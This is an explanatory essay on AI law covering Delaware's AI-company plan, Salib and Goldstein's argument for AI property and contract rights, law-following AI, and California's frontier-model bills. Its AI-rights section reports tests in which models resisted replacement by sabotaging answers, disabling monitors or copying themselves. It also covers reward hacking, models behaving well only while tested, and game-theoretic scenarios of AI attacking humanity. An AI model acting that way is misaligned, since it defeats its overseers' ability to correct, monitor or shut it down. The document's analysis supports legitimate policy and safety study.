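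Money is another motive. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue, and is worried about losing companies to Texas and Nevada. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April the investor Mark Cuban had urged a state to let people form companies with AI agents, and Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" This is the competition between states that LoPucki described. But the direct gain would be modest at first. At the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, even 10,000 AICs would bring in $10 million, about half a percent of what the state already collects from companies.

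### The House Oversight Committee's inquiry

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which firms use rules they helped write to keep out competitors.

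WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that Comer asked for documents going back to 1 January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of 9 November. TechRadar adds that he demanded safety assessments and warned that Congress might legislate. Burns shares some of Comer's worries but also fears federal legislation, because a federal takeover of company law could destroy Delaware's business of registering companies.

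Part of the inquiry concerns Norm Ai, the firm building the system. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that the plan's two public authors were the official who would run the trial and Norm Ai's founder. Patibanda-Sanchez's department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying the firm. Delaware Public Media later found a $10,000 payment for consulting, made in September. Griffith responded that her subcommittee had worked separately from the Secretary of State and had focused on protecting residents. The payment is small and does not show that Norm Ai shaped the draft to its own advantage, but the department's refusal to answer made that suspicion harder to dismiss.

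Meyer questioned the timing of the letter, which arrived shortly before an election, and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down" before responding. No fuller public answer is known. The AI Commission still had questions about the draft in late October and had not sent it to the legislature, which returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need approval from three-fifths of the members of each house.

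## Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI property and contract rights

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want the law to let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the Virginia Law Review published in 2026, they argue that these private-law rights would make a violent conflict between people and AI less likely. The argument depends only on what a capable system would gain or lose by attacking people, not on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights. Missouri's bill would rule the proposal out. Delaware's AIC would not give AI systems these rights either, because the company's profits would go to its member and not to the AI agent.

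### An AI system with goals of its own

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is about AGI, by which they mean systems that can replace human labour across much of the economy and carry out long plans. They think such a system becomes dangerous when it has three features.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system whose goals conflict with ours. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing in a goal, so a system may learn something that merely went along with the reward. Researchers trained a program to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race.

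It can also reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. Salib and Goldstein cite CICERO, a program that played the board game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by making and breaking alliances. Finally, it has what they call moderate power: people cannot reliably control it, but it could not be sure of defeating them without serious losses.

The other premise is that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete it or retrain it to have different goals. The developer has a strong commercial reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% is worth much less than a replacement that overlaps by 80%. If the system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the developer's side. The developer benefits from replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk that it fights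 back.

In two studies, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped small mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the software monitoring them, or tried to copy themselves to another server. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the system with punishment would not help. It already expects deletion if humans get their way, and a fine or criminal conviction cannot make that worse.

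### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
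|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. If the humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving the humans alone. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, meaning that it gives them a better result whatever the humans do. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies to the humans.

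Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side can gain by changing only its own move.

The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They also assume that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. If a one-sided attack were so destructive that it yielded the attacker only 2,500, ignoring the other side would be the best reply to being ignored, and peace would be possible without any new rights. They accept that other games might fit the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it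 is the hardest to escape.

Treating humanity as one player is a large simplification, since a developer, its customers and a foreign government may want different things. Salib and Goldstein defend treating the AIs as one player by arguing that millions of copies with identical goals could act together. They leave open how the law should count AI systems.

### A right not to be harmed

The obvious remedy is a law against deleting AI systems or changing their goals without their consent. Many people who worry about AI suffering want something like this. Such a law would still let the developer make the system work all day, so in the next game the humans' hostile move is to "exploit" the AIs, and the AIs' peaceful move is to "obey".

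| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

With these numbers, the law does prevent a war. If humans exploit the AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking. If the AIs obey, humans get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Oddly, this peace depends on the exploitation. If humans stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would do best by attacking, which would get them 5,000.

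The peace also depends on a lucky choice of payoffs. The protection gives the AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. To keep the peace, the AIs must end up with more than 1,000 and the humans with more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could meet both conditions.

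The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Everything the right gives them comes out of the humans' share, so humans would gain by repealing it. Humans would be more tempted to act if they expected AI systems to become stronger, because attacking now would be safer than attacking later. Historians have explained some wars between rising and declining states this way. If the AIs expect the right to disappear, they have the same incentives as in the first game.

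### Trade and a second equilibrium

Salib and Goldstein propose contract rights because a contract can leave both sides better off. Suppose an AI system needs computing time for its own project and a hospital needs a new vaccine. They could trade, but whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so the two would not trade without a court to enforce the deal.

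A court changes the payoffs. If one side cheats, the court makes it pay what it owes, and each side ends up with 2 after legal costs. Each side now does better by performing, whatever the other does. A side that performs earns 3 instead of 2 if the other also performs, and 2 instead of 1 if the other does not.

Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. A court can enforce an agreement about a vaccine. The authors' idea is that thousands of small agreements would make peace more valuable than war. At 3 per round, trade is worth 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than a successful attack. The game then looks like this:

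| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best reply if the other side trades, but attacking is still better if the other side attacks. The game therefore has two equilibria, one peaceful and one violent, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

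Salib and Goldstein think the players would choose trade because its payoff is much higher. Their minimum payoff of 5,001 is far too low to make that likely. An AI that expected to earn 5,001 from trade should attack unless it was at least 99.9% sure that humans would trade too, because trading with an attacker leaves it with nothing. If trade were worth 10,000, a one in six chance that humans would trade would be enough. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but peace is likely only if the gains from trade are large or the players strongly trust each other.

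The other two rights support the contracts. Without property rights, the developer could confiscate whatever the AI system earned. Without the right to sue for harm, people could threaten to destroy the system unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants and took their assets, until foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

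Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They think a right to reproduce would be dangerous because software copies itself easily, and that a right to privacy would let a system hide new abilities. They also reject a right to self-improvement. They make no firm recommendation on voting or free speech, noting that foreign companies do business without either.

Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. The evidence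 is also only suggestive for AI, because the parties were all human, needed roughly the same things from each other, and could not copy themselves.

### How much the future has to matter

The count of 1,667 rounds gives payoffs in the distant future the same weight as payoffs today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting future payoffs, or giving them less weight, would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. The standard condition for cooperation in a repeated game shows that this is true only if the discount is very small. The figures that follow are illustrations based on the article's payoffs, not results from it.

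In the trading game without a court, T is the payoff from cheating a partner who performs (5), R is the payoff when both perform (3), and P is the payoff when neither does (1). The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or if the relationship might end. Suppose each side performs until the other cheats and then never performs again.

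- Performing in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Cheating now is worth T in this round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Performing is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Partners who value the next round at least half as much as this one could keep trading honestly without a court.

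A successful attack ends the game, so the victim cannot punish the attacker in later rounds. The attacker collects 5,000 and then nothing, so T is 5,000 and P is 0, while R is still 3. The threshold rises to (5,000 − 3)/5,000, or 0.9994.

| Discount factor | Value of trading forever | Rounds before trade beats an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
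| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never |

A 1% chance in each round that humans will confiscate everything lowers the discount factor to 0.99, and then no amount of trade is worth as much as an attack. How strict the condition is in practice depends on the length of a round. An AI system that made one such deal a day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade. If it made one deal a year, it could discount the future by only 0.06% a year to still prefer trade. The gains from trade might also grow as technology improved, which would favour trade, but an attacker would then have more to seize.

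The article's model also makes peace look easier by fixing an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however long it has been trading, so an attacker gives up everything it earned before. A real system might trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack. It would compare the 5,000 only with the trade still to come. This matters most if the players know when trade will end, because near the end there is little trade left to lose. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game with no fixed last round.

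### What people could still sell

Trade keeps the peace between people and AI systems only while people have something to offer. At first, people would own nearly all the computers, but once they had sold those, they would have to sell their labor. An AI system that could do every job better than people might not need their labor.

Salib and Goldstein reply that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns. An AI system whose goal was to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its computers, because controlling repair robots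 would take up computing time that it could use to find primes.

Whether the proposal works depends on which resource the AI is short of. Suppose a repair takes a robot one hour of chip time and two units of energy, while a human worker uses no chip time but needs ten units of energy to live. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI should hire the human. If energy is scarce, it should use the robot, and it has a reason to take the energy humans use. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would then fail and the AI would "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would invent better energy sources, leaving chips as the main shortage.

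Comparative advantage also does not ensure that people's work will pay enough to live on. The work of Britain's horses did not pay enough to cover their keep. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could be paid very well to keep valuable computers running. They also suggest forbidding AI systems from improving at tasks that people do best. That would protect human jobs, but people would lose the benefit of having the work done better.

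### Whether wealth buys power

An AI system with a bank account could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI rights partly for this reason. Salib and Goldstein take the danger seriously but think it arises only in a narrow range of cases. They argue that a weak system would remain under human control even if it had money. If a system were strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, they think humans would die whether or not it had rights.

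For the remaining systems, those of moderate power, rights would increase the danger only if a system used them to become so strong that it no longer feared war or gained from trade. Otherwise, Salib and Goldstein argue, rights help, because without them war is practically certain.

This reply depends heavily on how likely war is without AI rights. Suppose, with invented figures, that granting rights cuts the chance of war to 5% but makes the AI so strong that humanity would lose a war 90% of the time. Humanity's overall chance of losing is then 4.5%. If war were certain without rights and humanity had a 30% chance of losing it, granting rights would be a great improvement. But if the chance of war without rights were only 10%, with the same 30% chance of losing it, the overall chance of losing would be 3%, and granting rights would increase the risk. Salib and Goldstein's model assumes the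 first case, and they offer little evidence about how likely that case is.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. An AI system could lose its contracts and property if it improved itself without human oversight, bought weapons or sought political influence. It might have to log how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much power the system had gained, because a forbidden upgrade may not harm anyone at the time.

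Humans could also increase what the AI would lose by going to war. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a device that crippled the world's production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Such a device would be dangerous, however, because a false alarm or a terrorist could set it off.

Even if peace held, its terms might become less favourable to people. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would therefore expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% from a war and people would expect 8%. A deal would still be possible, but the AI would have no reason to accept less than 72%.

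### Promises people might break

A later legislature could repeal the rights, and a government short of money could tax AI systems until their property was worthless. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would have a selfish reason to keep the rights in place, because they would otherwise lose the vaccines and inventions that trade with AI systems brought them. Governments rarely tax foreign companies out of existence, even though those companies cannot vote.

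Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting the rights as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. People could still force weak systems to work for nothing, so giving up that power at that stage would show that they were sincere. Some current systems are probably not ready. For example, one customer talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

The reply is weaker for real people than for the single player in the model. Everyone would share the long-term benefits of trade, but the developer would lose its property at once, and a politician facing an election might gain from confiscating an unpopular machine's savings. Salib and Goldstein also undermine this reply elsewhere. To reassure readers that granting rights too early could be reversed, they predict that people would unite to override the rights if an AI system did something terrifying. An AI system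 could make the same prediction, and it would have to worry about losing its rights because of another system's behaviour.

Salib and Goldstein also reject the objection that law makes no difference when the stakes are this high. Some scholars of international relations think this about treaties, because no world government enforces them, but Salib and Goldstein reply that developers, judges and police officers follow domestic law every day. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract just because it might help to prevent a war, and Thaler's cases suggest that Salib and Goldstein are right. They add that even if law could not change what each side stands to gain, the AIs could learn from a statute which of the two equilibria humans were aiming for.

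### Systems that do not bargain

The model assumes that AI systems pursue stable goals and respond sensibly to rewards. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption by pointing out that companies are trying to build such systems, because agents that can pursue goals are worth more. They also see an advantage in basing their proposal on observable behaviour rather than on consciousness, which people cannot observe.

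But a system can pursue a goal competently and still have little reason to trade. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has no use for money after that. If a system wants to prevent anyone from ever switching it off, people would be unwise to sell it that protection, whatever it offered. The prime-number hunter suits the argument unusually well because its work never ends and it can always use more computing power.

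The evidence that AI training goes wrong also counts against this part of the argument. Training that gives a system the wrong goals might also give it inconsistent goals, or habits that make no sense in new circumstances. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is harder if either side doubts that the other is rational.

The proposal does little about people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Salib and Goldstein also expect that nobody will know exactly when AI systems are about to reach moderate power, which makes it hard to identify the latest safe date for granting rights. They call their ideas about defence "mere sketches".

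### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and they warn that agents without respect for the law could endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the proposal's main innovation as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that an agent would have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person.

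If a construction firm told its AI agent to win a public contract by secretly agreeing prices with a competitor, an agent that simply served its owner would comply, while a law-following agent would refuse even though refusing would cost the firm money. This difference matters more when the owner is a government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power.

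Imposing a legal duty on an agent that owns nothing could still change what people do, as Solum argued about trees. The duty could serve as a standard for those who train, test and buy the agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that agents acting in the world will either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems must have private-law rights before legal duties can deter them, because a system without those rights has nothing to lose. In a footnote on O'Keefe's proposal, they contrast training that makes a system want to obey with penalties that give it an external reason to obey.

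Suppose the construction firm's agent has property of its own, stands to gain $200,000 from the illegal deal and has a 5% chance of being caught. If it owns $1 million and a court could take all of it, its expected loss is only $50,000, so the penalty does not deter it. But if a conviction would also bar it from future business worth $10 million to it, the expected loss rises by $500,000 and it should refuse. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that the prospect of future trade gives an AI system a reason to obey the law, but that reason depends on the chance of being caught. A law-following agent would refuse even if nobody could catch it, provided its training had worked.

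Salib and Goldstein assume that nobody can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and obeying the law is one such goal. An agent rewarded for lawful behaviour might learn only to avoid getting caught. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also distinguishes a system that accepts the law as a standard for its conduct from one that tries only to escape punishment. A defender of law-following AI can reply that the law is written down and courts interpret it, so it is an easier target for training than human values in general.

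Developers would also have to choose which laws to include. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier blog post on the idea, required obedience only to "some defined set" of rules made by humans. A critic responded that an AI system following human preferences would obey the sensible laws anyway, but this offers little protection if the human whose preferences it follows wants to break them.

Laws written for people may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when humans do them but could be harmful at a machine's speed or scale. A person has a right to file a complaint with a public office, but an agent that files ten million could shut the office down without breaking any rule. In the abstract of *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and his co-authors call their account "only a first step". The two camps do talk to each other, and O'Keefe and Salib both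 co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars and does not claim that they agreed.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could test. They could take agents trained to obey the law and give them a profitable chance to break it, in a situation unlike their training and with no sign that anyone was watching. If the agents still obeyed, and kept obeying as they became more capable, duties could work without rights, and Salib and Goldstein would be wrong that rights must come first. One set of good results would not be enough, because a system that can reason strategically may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

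Another test would repeat the studies in which models resisted replacement, but offer some models computing time for their own goals in exchange for cooperating. Researchers could honour the deal and see whether these models resisted less often than models offered nothing. They could then raise the reward for cheating to find out when the deal stopped working. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would lose its main mechanism if honoured deals made no difference. If deals worked on systems whose legal training had failed, that would strongly support the proposal.

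Neither experiment could show how a system would behave once it was powerful enough to win a war, and waiting for that evidence would be reckless. The results could also favour combining the two methods, with developers training agents to obey the law and legislatures adding property rights in case the training fails. If both methods failed, the remaining option would be to forbid creating such systems until developers could make them safe. Salib and Goldstein say this might be wise but doubt that politics and competition between countries would allow it.

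## California's attempt to regulate the training of large models

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to meet safety conditions before training a very large AI model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Both cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and identify them by a compute threshold, which is the amount of training calculation above which legal duties apply.

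### How a compute threshold works

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out the adjustments. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

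Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20% above California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation then counts only those in use. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

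SB 1047's second test was whether the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the model above takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs $167 million, so the bill would have covered it. At $1 an hour, training would cost $83 million and the model would be exempt. The cost test kept the bill from applying to small companies, but it also meant that a fall in chip prices could exempt a model without making it any safer.

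### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

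Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control;
- write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted version and put senior staff in charge of following it.

The shutdown duty would have covered only copies the developer controlled. A company that published its model's weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

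The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model or using it commercially if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition did not apply to training or reasonable testing, so the bill set conditions on making a model but did not ban any model for its size. Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

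The main standard was reasonable care, as in negligence law. The Attorney General could have sued for a court order, damages and punitive damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $167 million model, the maximum would have been about $17 million for a first violation and $50 million for each later one. Courts could also have disregarded the legal separation between companies that had structured their group to avoid liability, the kind of abuse that Bryson and her co-authors feared from electronic persons.

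### The veto

OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A Delicate Balance*. Wiener answered that the cost test exempted most startups and that California had to act because Congress had been slow to regulate technology, as West Hawaii Today reported in *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous".

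Companies that publish their models' weights objected to the bill's requirement that they assess what other people might do with modified copies, because they could neither fully foresee nor control it. A supporter could reply that nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to make that assessment before publishing.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for the veto. He wrote that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe,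 and accepted that California might have to act alone.

His first reason is hard to reconcile with his wish to protect innovation, because a bill that covered small models would have burdened far more companies. His second reason applies better to a hiring program than to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because such a model is dangerous for what it can do, whoever is using it. The lack of evidence was a better reason in 2024, when no AI model had come close to causing a critical harm.

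The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it. That understates the bill, because a court could have found a developer's policy inadequate and blocked a release. According to Legal Dive, Wiener said that after the veto, companies building an extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

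### What SB 53 requires

Newsom asked a group of academics, including the AI scholar Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models, and SB 53 cites the resulting report. The bill's final version passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

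The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), drops the cost test and defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover certain topics, such as the protection of weights and the company's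 internal use of its models, but the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

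SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A company that punishes a whistleblower must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

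| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; some fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before training | Security, shutdown capability, safety protocol | None tied to the start of training |
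| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a published transparency report |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
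| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The penalty also applies only to large developers, so a well-funded startup with little revenue must report incidents but would not face this penalty for failing to do so.

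### What the threshold misses

Laws most often define frontier models by compute, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but developers can now improve a model in several ways that add little or nothing to its total training compute.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. SB 53 counts this computing, but the 6ND formula no longer estimates it well, because the model may generate a hundred answers and learn from only a few. A regulator therefore depends more on the developer's records. The extra training can also use little computing relative to what it achieves. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on the original model and 5 × 10^24 on teaching it to reason, the total would still be below the threshold.

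Inference, or running a finished model, does not count toward training compute. A model may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong if it spends a hundred times longer on it, even though its training compute has not changed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists inference as one of four loopholes, along with fine-tuning, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and reusing what an earlier model has learned.

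Distillation is a common form of reuse in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". A student with 10^11 parameters trained on 5 × 10^12 tokens needs 3 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of what our trillion-parameter model needed, yet it may acquire much of the teacher's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out the teacher's training creates a loophole. SB 53 adds up the computing that a developer uses to modify an existing model, but a student is arguably a new model.

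Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Meanwhile, spending on the largest models keeps rising, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

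Defenders answer that the threshold is only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents it as a way to identify models that may be high-risk and trigger further scrutiny. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. The defence is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because the law may not require anyone to examine them. The legislature concedes in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may need more legislation.

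It therefore matters how quickly a state can change the threshold. SB 1047 directed an agency to update it by regulation every year. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can change a definition far more easily than legislatures can, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court.

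### New York, Illinois and California's later bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53 and signed it that December. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits, which SB 53 left out.

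California returned to the idea of outside checks on AI in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 grew out of a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would assess AI systems, and AB 1405 out of a plan for a register of AI auditors. Newsom also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

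In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law with California's 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue line and 15-day deadline. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a state Senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

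### The federal effort to override state laws

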